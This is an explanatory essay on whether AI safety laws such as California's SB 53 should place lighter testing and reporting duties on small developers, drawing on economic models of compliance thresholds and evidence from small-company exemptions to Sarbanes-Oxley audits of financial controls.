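# Lighter safety duties for small AI developers, and what exempting small firms did in finance

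## Why a law might ask less of a small firm

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place lighter duties on small developers than on large ones. A scaled obligation is a legal duty that is lighter, later or absent for firms below a set size. The size at which the full duty begins is its threshold, which lawmakers may set by revenue, market value, staff or computing power. Scaled obligations are old and common in labour, environmental and securities law. In AI law, the question is whether a developer with 30 staff should owe the same testing and reporting as one with billions of dollars in revenue.

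Some small companies build large models. Arcee AI, a firm of 30 people, had just released a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) when Bort (2026) described it in *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch*. Arcee counts the model among the largest open models that any US company has trained. Most requirements of SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, apply only to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These limits are meant to spare smaller companies and less capable systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that, like California's, centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi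 and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

The safety duties are of two kinds. An evaluation duty is a legal duty to test an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The developer's own staff, a contractor or an outsider with no commercial tie to the company may run the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first outlined the approach behind SB 53, favours adding outsiders because they are independent, numerous and varied. A reporting duty is a legal duty to publish or file safety plans, test results or incidents. Anyone drafting a duty to report incidents has to settle which events count, what a report must contain, who receives it and who must file it, which can depend on the firm's size.

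### The fixed cost of compliance

The economic case for scaled obligations starts with the fact that much of the work of obeying a rule is the same for every firm. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) collected examples from American law. A firm that hires five people a year has to learn whether a rule applies, work out what it requires, design forms, train staff and check that they comply, just as a firm that hires five hundred does. A company that sells shares to the public prepares much the same disclosure document for a tiny offering as for one of $100 million. Large firms can also employ a full-time compliance specialist, while in a small firm the job often falls to the owner.

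A jewellery company with 90 employees told a Senate committee that it spent $2,500 a year on publications, seminars and lawyers to interpret regulations, and a laundry business with 350 employees put its paperwork costs at about $210,000 a year. Bradford is wary of such testimony because firms have a strong political reason to exaggerate their costs. He is equally wary of forecasts by agencies, which have a reason to understate them. Still, most of the studies he reviewed, using different methods, found that for many rules the cost per unit of size falls as the firm grows.

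The benefit of regulating a firm depends on how much the firm does. A firm that does nothing causes no harm for regulation to prevent. A lift helps far more disabled visitors in a building that ten thousand people enter each day than in one that two people enter. Accurate disclosure protects more money when the share offering is large.

Put together, these observations give a formula. Let S be the size of a firm, F the fixed cost of complying, v the further cost per unit of size, and b the benefit of the rule per unit of size. Compliance then costs F + vS and yields bS. The duty pays only where bS exceeds F + vS, that is, above the size

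S* = F / (b − v)

Below S*, society spends more on the firm's compliance than it gets back. The formula works only if b is larger than v. Otherwise the rule costs society more than it returns at every firm size and there should be no rule, so Bradford assumes from the start that the rule does more good than harm across all firms combined.

As an invented example, suppose a testing duty costs any developer $200,000 a year plus 0.01% of revenue, and prevents harm worth 0.1% of revenue. The harm prevented equals the cost when annual revenue is S*, which here is $200,000 divided by 0.0009, or about $222 million.

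| Yearly revenue | Cost of complying | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $202,000 | $20,000 | −$182,000 |
| $222 million | about $222,000 | about $222,000 | about zero |
| $2 billion | $400,000 | $2,000,000 | +$1,600,000 |

The threshold depends heavily on b, the number people know least about. If the same duty prevented harm worth 0.2% of revenue, the threshold would fall to about $105 million. At 0.02%, it would rise to $2 billion. So the model is a good reason to have some threshold, but it is little use for deciding where to set it.

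An exemption also creates costs, because regulators have to enforce the threshold and firms have to work out whether they qualify, as may their customers. Bradford therefore argues that an exemption should be granted only if it saves more than these costs. If they came to $50,000 a firm in the example, the threshold would drop to about $167 million, and if they reached $200,000, no firm would be small enough to exempt.

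The model also does not justify protecting small firms for their own sake. Bradford imagines five identical firms, each of which would pay 100 to comply with a rule that yields a benefit of 90 per firm. Exempting them makes sense if they must stay separate. But if they could merge at a cost of 50, and the merged firm could comply for 350 and yield a benefit of 450, it would be better to apply the rule and let them merge, because the benefit would exceed the total cost of 400. By the same reasoning, a firm that cannot afford to comply with a rule worth more than it costs should close.

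Bradford would measure S by whatever quantity the rule's benefit grows with, which need not be revenue. For a minimum wage it could be hours worked, and for a pollution limit it could be the amount discharged. Where that quantity is hard to observe, he would use a proxy such as sales. Where the benefit depends on two quantities, he would allow a test that combines them. SB 53's combination of revenue and computing power fits that description.

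This argument assumes that harm grows with a firm's size, though not necessarily in a straight line. Bradford shows that some exemption follows whenever the benefit of regulation starts from zero and rises with firm size, because the smallest firms still pay nearly all of F while preventing almost no harm. The argument would fail only for a harm that a very small firm can cause on the same scale as a very large one.

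Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, had reached a similar view in a different way. In their model, the regulator taxes harmful activity, collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money, and firms differ because managerial ability is scarce. They found that when compliance has economies of scale, a tiered rule can leave some people better off than a uniform rule and nobody worse off, but only in certain circumstances.

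A later model, in Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017), gives less support to exemptions. Kaplow notes that Brock and Evans assume the regulator can observe how productive each firm is, which real regulators cannot do. He removes that assumption and lets firms enter, leave and change their output in response to the rule. Higher fixed costs then need not justify a higher threshold, and it may be best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is. This is because some firms that used to comply shrink to get under a higher threshold. Their lower output reduces harm, but producing without the safeguards increases it, so total harm can rise or fall. Compliance costs also have a small benefit in this model, since they discourage output that harms other people. Bradford's formula takes the size of each firm as given, so it omits these effects.

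### Forms of relief

Full exemption is the bluntest way to lighten a duty. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, does not count a firm with fewer than 15 workers as an employer. In the model, this removes the duty's entire cost and benefit.

A law can give small firms a simpler duty instead of a full exemption, which keeps some of the duty's benefit and saves some of its cost. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, has offered small companies less burdensome registration forms. Bradford sketches a building code that requires lifts, flashing alarms and Braille signs in large buildings, only the alarms and signs in medium ones, and only the signs in very small ones. Each tier has its own fixed cost and benefit, so even the lightest is not worth imposing below a certain size, but that size is smaller than it would be for the full code.

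Lawmakers can also delay a duty. This helps if F falls in the meantime, which may happen when outside suppliers learn to do the work once and sell it to many firms. Bradford gives the example of standard pension plans, which small employers can buy for less than a plan of their own. But a delay can turn into a permanent exemption. In *Should Size Matter When Regulating Firms?*, Anginer, Narayanan and colleagues (2012) describe how small listed companies received several postponements of an audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US accounting law of 2002, before Congress permanently exempted them.

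Lower fines leave the duty in place but weaken the reason to obey it. One proposal in Congress would have waived the penalty for a small business's first paperwork offence.

Free help is the only one of these measures that cuts the cost without reducing the benefit. A 1996 US statute required agencies to publish guides for small businesses and created an ombudsman to speak for them. The state has to pay for a guide, but only once for thousands of readers. If guides and ready-made tests halved F in the example above, the threshold would fall from $222 million to $111 million, and the duty would become worth imposing on every firm between those two sizes. *The California Report* says that governments can lower the cost of reporting for AI developers with a well-designed filing system and fewer duplicate requests, and that developers already produce much of the information for their own use.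 The last point is probably truer of a large laboratory than of a company with 30 staff.

### Objections to lighter duties

Richard Pierce, a law professor whom Bradford sets out to answer, argued in 1998 that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation exists to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Dry cleaners, for example, are a common source of toxic pollutants, and Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) suggests that four or five national chains might be better for the environment than tens of thousands of small shops.

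Kaplow adds a legal reason to think small firms are riskier. They often cannot pay the damages a court awards and have less reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains them less. This is a standard argument for regulating in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards, but the firms it best applies to are often exempt. An exemption can also shift harmful work to exempt firms. Kaplow cites evidence that US production moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this worsened air quality.

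Bradford replies that if Pierce is right, the threshold should be lowered rather than abolished, because the very smallest firms still pay F. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle how much lower the threshold should be.

It is hard to tell whether small firms break rules more often, because official records show only the firms that were caught. Anginer and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of backdating, in which a company pretends that it granted share options to its executives on an earlier day, when the price was lower. They used the grant dates and the pattern of share prices around them to estimate the likelihood of backdating, whether or not anyone had investigated. The likely backdaters had an average market value of $213 million, against $284 million for all the firms in the sample (both figures are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very large firms).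 The firms that the authorities investigated averaged $1.8 billion, so the case files alone would suggest that backdating was an offence of large companies. The finding gives Pierce only modest support, because it concerns one offence among listed companies and the likely offenders were only a quarter smaller than the sample average. It gives a stronger reason not to judge exemptions by enforcement records.

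A threshold also gives firms just below it a reason not to grow. In *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, Sullivan (2025) proposes addressing this by phasing relief out more slowly as firms expand.

Another objection to exemptions is that a victim is no less hurt because the firm was small. ITIF (2012), a think tank that wants policy to ignore firm size, lists several duties from which small US businesses are routinely exempt, including reporting workplace accidents and giving notice of layoffs. A worker at a small firm needs that notice as much as anyone. The cost model does not address this objection, and neither does Bradford, who confines himself to economic arguments. Protecting people at a small firm costs more per head because F is spread over fewer of them. Whether that justifies leaving them unprotected depends on what one thinks people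 are owed, which an estimate of b cannot settle.

### Finding out whether an exemption did harm

Legislatures have exempted small firms from financial rules many times, so researchers can study what followed. But simply comparing exempt firms with covered ones can mislead, because small firms differ from large ones in other ways. For example, they have fewer accountants and less settled procedures, so they might well issue restatements, which are corrections of published accounts, more often even under identical rules.

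Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 8% of small firms and 4% of large ones restate in the year before an exemption, and 10% and 5% in the year after it. The gap in the second year is five percentage points, but the exemption can't explain all of it, because four of those points were there before. Comparing small firms only with their own past is better, and gives a rise of two points. But the rate for large firms also rose by one point although their rules had not changed, so something other than the exemption, perhaps a recession, was affecting restatements.

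Difference-in-differences allows for both problems. It takes the change among firms affected by a rule and subtracts the change among similar unaffected firms: (10 − 8) − (5 − 4) = 1 percentage point. The estimate is reliable only if small firms would otherwise have followed the same trend as large ones. A credit squeeze that hit only small firms would make it unreliable, so researchers usually check whether the two groups followed the same trend in earlier years.

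Another approach is to compare firms just above and just below the threshold. If the threshold is a market value of $100 million, a company worth $98 million and one worth $102 million are much alike except that only the larger one owes the duty. Kaplow cites a study of this general type by Holder, Karim and Robin, who found that the financial reporting of exempt firms suffered relative to that of firms only moderately larger. Such comparisons provide little evidence about firms far from the threshold. They are also unreliable if firms choose their side of it, because a company that has held its value down to avoid an audit is not comparable to one that has not.

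Raw figures on costs can mislead too. Bradford points out that comparisons of spending by large and small firms often set large firms under the full rule against small firms under a diluted one. This affects how to interpret a result that Sullivan reports from Trebbi and Zhang, who measured the share of labour costs that US firms devote to regulatory tasks. The share rises with size up to about 500 employees, where it is 40 to 50 percent higher than in the smallest firms, and then falls. One would expect such a rise if firms lose their exemptions as they grow, though it appears to contradict the fixed-cost model. Sullivan concludes that relief ends too early.

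The effects of an exemption are hardest to measure when the duty it removes was how problems were found. Auditors discover errors, and companies then correct them in public. Without the auditor, restatements may fall while errors rise, and the fall would look like an improvement even in a careful difference-in-differences estimate. Likewise, a developer that doesn't have to test its models or report incidents would have a clean record whether or not anything had gone wrong. Researchers therefore look for outcomes they can observe without the duty, such as share prices, which Anginer and colleagues used, and bank failures, which are hard to hide.

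## Small listed companies exempted from audits of their financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Section 404 covers internal controls, which are a company's own procedures for keeping its accounts correct and preventing theft and error, such as requiring two people to approve every large payment.

Section 404(a) requires the managers of every listed company to state each year whether its financial controls work (the management assessment). Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to test the controls and report on them (auditor attestation). Neither the managers nor the auditor may call the controls effective if they find a material weakness, a gap serious enough that a material error in the accounts could go unnoticed.

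Small companies must make the management assessment but do not need the attestation. An outside auditor still checks their accounts, and considers the controls to judge where errors are likely. The auditor must tell the company in writing about any material weakness it finds, but it gives investors no opinion on the controls and leaves many of them untested. Because the exemption removes one check among several, it would probably do less harm than abolishing the audit.

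### From delay to exemption

The exemption grew out of a series of delays, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, recounts in *Internal Controls* (2013). Companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of $75 million or more owed both duties, management assessment and auditor attestation, from fiscal years ending in mid-November 2004 or later. The SEC first told smaller companies to obtain attestations from April 2005, then postponed the date several times, finally to June 2010, because of concerns about cost and whether managers and auditors were ready. Management assessments began for these companies in December 2007. In July 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from attestation in the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that reformed financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The exemption covered about 5,500 companies,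 or 61% of all public companies, and later changes extended it to many newly listed and low-revenue ones.

The delays gave an early sign of what investors thought of the duty. Companies end their fiscal years on different dates, so a single postponement gave some of them more extra time than others. A 2007 study by Ivy Zhang, cited in the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), found that small companies with a longer extension gained 1.3% in market value relative to those with a shorter one. The median small company in the study was worth $22 million, so the gain came to roughly $290,000. Among larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, Zhang found no significant difference. *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007) reviewed the early research on compliance costs, share prices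 and companies leaving the stock market, and found qualified support for the view that the act hurt small firms, at least initially.

### What an attestation costs

For *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), GAO drew a random sample of 98 companies that had lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. They had risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay for a trial run, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. Because growing companies pay more for audits anyway, GAO also ran a regression that controlled for revenue, in which fees were 19% higher for companies required to have their controls audited than for exempt ones. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies.

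In 2019, the SEC estimated the total cost of attestation at $210,000 per company per year. This is close to GAO's estimate, but GAO measured the rise in audit fees. Two academic estimates are much lower. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017) put the rise in audit fees at 8.8%, or about $100,000 a year, and warned that staff time and outside consultants could add a lot to this. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated $73,165 a year by comparing fee growth at companies worth less than $300 million that had to obtain attestations with fee growth at exempt companies.

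At the high end, companies that answered a GAO survey attributed about $350,000 of their 2012 audit fees, or 29%, to attestation. The survey included companies worth up to $10 billion. Differences in company size explain much of the disagreement between the dollar estimates. The percentage estimates, 13% from GAO and 8.8% from Chaplinsky and colleagues, are closer together than the dollar estimates of $219,000 and $100,000.

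Companies do not disclose separately what they pay for attestation, the auditor's opinion on their financial controls. The law and the auditing standards require a single integrated audit, in which the auditor's tests of a control support both that opinion and the opinion on the accounts, so the company receives one bill and discloses one total. Researchers have to infer the price of attestation from changes in that total, which also have other causes. A company usually loses its exemption because it has grown. It may have paid for some of the work a year early, and part of what it pays in the first year is a one-time start-up cost. The company's internal costs are also hard to isolate, because the software that documents financial controls is often used for other purposes.

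A survey by Alexander and colleagues, covering roughly 2007 and 2008, found that audit fees made up just under half of companies' spending on Section 404. Companies spent on average $676,000 on these fees, $434,000 on their own staff's time, $208,000 on consultants and $83,000 on other items. An exempt company does not save all of the rest, because it still has to carry out the management assessment.

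The cost of attestation has probably fallen since the first years. In 2007 the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work, told companies and auditors to concentrate on the controls most likely to let a material error through. The SEC later found that the average cost had dropped from about $821,000 to $584,000. Some companies have since had the opposite experience. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands, but PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

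Audit costs take up a larger share of revenue at small companies. According to GAO, total audit fees in 2011 averaged 3.4% of revenue at exempt companies that did without attestation and 1.2% at companies above the threshold, even though the exempt companies were paying only for the ordinary audit. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found the same pattern for the control audit and concluded that the 2007 reform had not made its cost fully proportional to size. They add that this does not prove the audit costs small companies more than it is worth. A yearly cost of $200,000 is 1% of a public float of $20 million, 0.27% of a float of $75 million and 0.03% of one of $700 million. In Bradford's model, attestation is justified for a company only if it prevents harm worth at least that share of its float each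 year.

Iliev (2010) studied companies near the $75 million line when the duty first took effect. The SEC cites the study's findings that audit costs rose significantly at small companies that had to comply, compared with exempt companies of similar size, and that the complying companies' shares performed worse. Iliev also found that the complying companies reported their earnings more conservatively. Their accounts seem to have improved, but investors valued the improvement at less than it cost.

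This is strong evidence about the early years but weaker evidence about attestation today. Until the end of 2007, companies with a float below $75 million did not have to provide a management assessment either, so Iliev measured the effect of both duties together. Companies were also building and documenting their controls for the first time. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, defenders of attestation argued that the cost would fall once companies only had to maintain those controls. Some companies also kept their float below the threshold to avoid the rule, which weakens the comparison.

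The fall in US corporate investment, which critics have also blamed on Section 404, began in 1999, three years before the act, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (2018).

### Restatements at exempt companies

The usual way to look for harm is to count restatements. From 2005 through 2011, exempt companies made up 60% of the companies that GAO studied and almost 64% of those that restated their accounts. Exempt companies were therefore almost a fifth more likely to restate than other companies. The share of exempt companies that restated peaked at 13% in 2006 and was 7.6% in 2011. It was higher than the share of other companies that restated in every year except 2005.

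These figures cannot show how attestation would have affected the exempt companies, which differed from the others in size and much else. A before-and-after comparison isn't possible either, because most of the exempt companies had never carried out the duty that Congress abolished. GAO found that, on average, 7.5% of exempt companies that obtained attestations voluntarily restated each year, against 8.9% of those that did not. But companies that volunteer for an audit of their controls probably have good ones already. The gap had also disappeared by 2011, when the rates were 7.7% and 7.6%.

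In *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?*, Holder, Karim and Robin (2013) made up for the missing "before" period by using what happened when the duty reached larger companies. They used a difference-in-differences design to estimate how much exempt companies' reporting quality would have improved if they had faced the duty too. Kaplow cites this study as evidence that exempt firms' reporting suffered.

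In more recent counts, exempt companies restated their accounts more often than other companies, though 2021 was an unusual year. They made up 49% of companies filing accounts that year but 77% of restatements. GAO reports that 60% of the exempt group's restatements came from special purpose acquisition companies, which are shells that raise money on the stock market to buy a real business later. Many of these shells restated, some twice, after SEC staff issued a statement on how they should account for warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). In 2023, after this wave had passed, exempt companies still made up 62% of restatements, or about 1.7 times as many per company as in the rest of the market.

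GAO also read 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). With samples this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven. Because every company in the sample had restated, the figures don't measure how often exempt companies make errors.

The SEC has published a more informative comparison, which separates mid-sized companies from the largest. The mid-sized companies have a float between $75 million and $700 million and revenue of at least $100 million.

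| | Smaller companies (exempt) | Mid-sized companies (mostly attested) | Largest companies (attested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers report ineffective controls, average for 2021–2024 | 41.8% | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| Managers report ineffective controls four years in a row, 2021–2024 | 24.9% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Company restates because of a material error, average for 2021–2023 | 5.4% | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The restatement figures leave out recently listed companies that have a separate exemption, except among the largest companies. Restatement rates differ mostly between the largest companies and everyone else. The relevant comparison for choosing a threshold is between exempt companies and the group just above them, and that gap is small. An SEC analysis of 2014 to 2016 even found a slightly lower rate among exempt companies, 2.5% against 2.7%.

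Exempt companies report ineffective controls far more often than mid-sized ones, and a quarter of them do so year after year. If weak controls let errors through, these companies should have to restate their accounts much more often. The SEC offers one explanation for why they don't: many have little or no revenue, so their accounts are simple and there is less to get wrong. Auditor attestation may also partly explain why larger companies report fewer weaknesses, because managers need not report a weakness that the auditor finds early enough for the company to fix before the end of the year.

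### Errors that nobody finds

The other explanation is detection bias: people may find fewer of the errors at exempt companies, where auditors test fewer controls. The rate that researchers observe is

restatement rate = error rate × share of errors found

The SEC's rates of 5.4% for exempt companies and 4.8% for mid-sized ones could understate the difference in accuracy if a smaller share of errors is found at exempt companies. If the same share is found in both groups, exempt companies make about an eighth more errors. But suppose, to use invented figures, that people find 80% of the errors at mid-sized companies and only 60% at exempt ones. The true error rates are then 6% for mid-sized companies and 9% for exempt ones, which is 50% higher.

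SEC officials told GAO in 2013 that exempt companies and others could differ in how likely errors are to be detected and how long detection takes. In GAO's data, restatements corrected an average of nine quarters of accounts at companies above the threshold and almost six at exempt ones. This may be because people find errors sooner at small companies, or because older errors there are never found.

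Restatements are better evidence of how far to trust a company that calls its controls effective. In 2009 the research firm Audit Analytics compared companies that had all made this claim, and found that those without an auditor's attestation restated their accounts 46% more often than those with one. The true gap may be wider, because the count leaves out errors that nobody caught.

### Fees saved and weaknesses hidden

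Ge, Koester and McVay tried to estimate the financial cost of these hidden weaknesses. They estimated that 9.3% of the exempt companies that called their controls effective had ineffective ones, and that attestation would reduce that share to 5.8%, according to a summary by freewritings.law (2018). They also tracked the later profits and share prices of the companies they suspected of misreporting.

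Ge and colleagues estimate that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimate that operating performance was $719 million lower because companies did not fix weaknesses they had not disclosed. Share prices were also slow to reflect the bad news, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. Shareholders of all exempt companies benefited from the savings, but the losses fell on shareholders of the few companies that misreported.

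Adding the two losses together would be wrong because the same damage may appear in both. A company whose profits suffer from unrepaired controls will also see its share price fall. The delay in prices also largely moves money between investors, since whoever sells before the news comes out gains what the buyer loses. The $719 million is therefore a better measure of the cost to society, and it is almost twice the amount saved in fees.

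Even so, it is not clear that attestation would have paid for itself. Auditors would have missed more than half of the misreporting, since 5.8% of companies would still have had undisclosed weaknesses. If the $719 million covers all the suspected misreporters, attestation would have prevented only about three-eighths of it, or $270 million, which is less than the $388 million in fees. The fee total also excludes staff time and the cost of consultants. The study makes a convincing case that the exemption did harm, but a weaker one that the harm outweighed the savings.

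Most exempt companies seem to consider attestation not worth buying. Only 6.9% bought one voluntarily in 2009, when many expected the duty to reach them soon, and the SEC puts the figure for 2024 at under 6%. But Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) found that when companies had reported weak controls and an auditor later attested that the controls were sound, the return that investors required on their shares fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Perhaps few exempt companies would gain that much. But the managers who decide may not want the scrutiny, and some of the benefit, such as greater trust in the stock market, goes to people outside the company.

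In the survey for GAO, 80% of companies that had obtained attestations said the attestations had improved the quality of their controls, and 46% said they had become better at preventing and detecting fraud. Far fewer reported wider gains, such as finding it easier to raise capital. Only a quarter of the companies contacted replied.

### Whether the managers' report is enough

The exemption would matter less if management's assessment alone revealed most weaknesses. *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* (Kinney and Shepardson, 2011) examines this using the staggered timetable, which put small companies under several combinations of management reports and audits between 2003 and 2008. Disclosures of material weaknesses increased substantially when small companies had their first control audits. But the study suggests that a compulsory management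 report without a control audit may be a cost-effective substitute at small companies. Audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company lost its exemption, compared with about 8% at companies that were already covered.

*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* gives further support to the management report, using companies worth less than $150 million. After exempt companies had to start assessing their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell by more than it did at small companies subject to attestation. The parts of their revenue and earnings that depend most on managers' discretion also fell by more. Some of this may be catching up, because the companies subject to attestation, which were larger, had been assessing their controls since 2004 and had probably already made the easiest improvements.

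These results can be reconciled with those of Holder and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues. A management report may capture much of the benefit of Section 404 for much less money, while an auditor's attestation adds to it by exposing managers who missed a weakness or kept quiet about it. Lawmakers then have to decide whether the added benefit is worth $75,000 to $220,000 a year at a company of a given size.

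The effect of exempting small companies depends on how good the control audits are. The PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, judged 15% of the control audits it inspected to be ineffective (Schroeder and Shepardson 2016, *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality?*). Radu and Zanella (2023), whom GAO cites, examined 53 companies that had to restate their accounts. For 34% of them, the auditor had reported ineffective controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. For the other 66%, the auditor had approved the controls and changed the opinion only after the problem was public. Among 53 comparable companies with reliable accounts, auditors had criticised the controls of only about 6%. An adverse opinion is therefore a useful warning, but a favourable one gives little assurance that the accounts are right.

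Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that, over two decades, companies have come to design controls that are easy to audit instead of controls that work. If that is right, some of the money spent on attestation pays for documents that do little to prevent errors.

A separate exemption lets a company of any size opt out of the control audit for a time after buying another business. A study reported in CPA Practice Advisor (2019) found that companies that opt out are more likely to misstate their accounts in the following year, and that their share prices react badly to the announcement. Because the exemption is not limited to small companies, small size alone cannot explain the result. But a company that expects trouble with its new business has more reason to opt out, so the study does not prove that skipping the audit caused the errors.

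### Weak controls and later fraud

Most restatements correct honest mistakes. A study of March 1995 to October 2020 counted 18,797 restatements and linked 312 of them, or 1.7%, to fraud. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of public companies, linked about 3% of all restatements from 2013 to 2022 to fraud, and 7% of those that corrected material errors. GAO found a similarly low share in a sample of 100. Even a perfect count of restatements would therefore be weak evidence of whether an exemption encourages fraud.

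Weak controls give some warning of fraud. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) studied 127 frauds that came to light through lawsuits or enforcement actions between 2005 and 2010. In 36 of these cases (28%), an auditor had already reported material weaknesses in the company's controls. Fraud was more likely to emerge within three years of such a report, and the link was strongest for fraud by top managers. Weak controls may give dishonest managers an opportunity, or they may reflect managers who care little about accurate accounts. Stronger controls would prevent fraud in the first case but might not in the second.

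A survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners partly supports the first explanation. It listed a lack of internal controls as the main contributor in 32% of fraud cases. In another 19%, someone had overridden existing controls, so more controls might not have helped.

Warnings of weak controls are of limited use to investors. Auditors had reported no material weakness before 91 of the 127 frauds, and fraud is rare enough that most companies with weak controls will never commit it. About 40% of exempt companies reported ineffective controls in 2024, so a warning does little to distinguish one exempt company from another. Donelson and colleagues also tested warnings from auditors, whereas investors in an exempt company usually have only the managers' own assessment, which is least reliable when the managers are committing the fraud.

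## Later exemptions for new and low-revenue listed companies

The permanent exemption of 2010 lets companies with a public float below $75 million skip auditor attestation. Two later changes extended this relief to bigger companies. Congress exempted most newly listed companies in 2012, and the SEC exempted companies with little revenue in 2020. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting every company with a float below $2 billion. The 2020 change is the most useful for research because it exempted companies that had been paying for attestations, so researchers can compare their records before and after.

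### Newly listed companies

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act of 2012 (the JOBS Act) created the emerging growth company, a newly listed company with yearly revenue below $1 billion. The limit rises with inflation and is now $1.235 billion. A company keeps the status for up to five years, but loses it sooner if its revenue passes the limit, it issues too much debt or its float reaches $700 million. An emerging growth company may go without attestation, publish less about its finances when it first sells shares, disclose less about executives' pay and skip shareholder votes on that pay.

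Congress based this exemption more on newness than on size. By 2017, emerging growth companies made up 375 of the 1,497 mid-sized companies, those with floats between $75 million and $700 million, according to the SEC's *Amendments to the Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2019). It also has the first useful count of how often these companies restate their accounts. The figures below are yearly averages for 2014 to 2016.

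| Share of companies that restated | Emerging growth companies (exempt) | Other smaller companies (exempt) | Mid-sized companies (attested) | Largest companies (attested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a material error | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| For any error | 13.5% | 8.5% | 9.9% | 10.8% |

Emerging growth companies restated most often on both measures. The lack of an attestation can't be the whole reason, because the other smaller companies also lacked one and restated no more often than the mid-sized companies. Emerging growth companies are also younger, and young companies are often still building their accounting departments. The table has no data from before the exemption that would separate the two causes.

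The largest companies had the fewest material restatements. But they had more restatements overall than the smaller exempt companies, perhaps because their accounts are more complicated or get more scrutiny.

The counts were also incomplete because companies often take years to correct an error. In the SEC's next count, published in *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020), the averages for material errors in the same three years had risen to 4.2%, 3.1%, 3.3% and 1.8%.

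The SEC also split companies by revenue. Among those with less than $100 million, 4.5% of emerging growth companies restated for a material error each year, against 3.2% of other exempt companies and 3.0% of attested ones. Above $100 million, the rates were 4.7%, 3.8% and 3.4%. The small advantage that exempt companies had in the first table disappears among companies of similar revenue. The SEC warns that its samples are too small to distinguish between rates this low with any confidence.

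Among companies with a float below $250 million, managers reported ineffective controls at 49.1% of emerging growth companies and 10.0% of attested companies. Above $250 million, the rates were 10.5% and 7.3%. But the larger emerging growth companies restated their accounts about as often as the smaller ones (14.4% and 14.1%, counting errors of every kind), while attested companies restated at rates of 9% to 10%. Managers of the larger emerging growth companies may have called their controls effective too readily, which is the kind of mistake an attestation is supposed to catch.

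Emerging growth companies in biotechnology are an exception to the high restatement rate. Lewis and White (2023), whom the SEC cites, found that they restated less often than comparable companies that listed before the JOBS Act and had to obtain attestations. The paper attributes this to their lack of product revenue and the simple accounting systems that go with it. The SEC gave much the same reason for its next exemption.

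### Share prices, research and new listings

A company that goes public usually sells its shares for less than they fetch on the first day of trading. This underpricing costs the existing owners money, and it tends to be larger when buyers know less about the company. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon found that companies eligible for the new status underpriced their shares by more than companies that had listed before the act. They put the audit fees for attestation at about $100,000 a year. On a $100 million offering, one extra percentage point of underpricing costs the owners about $1 million, or ten years of those fees.

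Investors in initial public offerings were responding to all the exemptions together, and probably more to the reduced disclosure than to the missing attestation. Most eligible companies took the status anyway, and Chaplinsky and colleagues infer that they expected the benefits to exceed the costs.

Some evidence suggests that companies put the money and attention they saved into research. Dambra and Gustafson (2021) found that companies with JOBS Act relief invested more after listing, and more efficiently, with the difference concentrated in innovative projects. They argue that the burdens of being public make managers avoid risky projects. Gao and Zhang (2019) found that companies subject to Section 404 obtained significantly fewer patents, and that other inventors cited those patents less. Section 404 also includes the management assessment, so this result, like Iliev's, can't isolate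 the effect of attestation.

In a survey of biotechnology companies, eight of the 11 emerging growth companies that answered expected a longer exemption to help their research spending, and six expected it to help hiring. These answers are weak support for a policy because they came from only 11 companies, all of which stood to gain from giving them.

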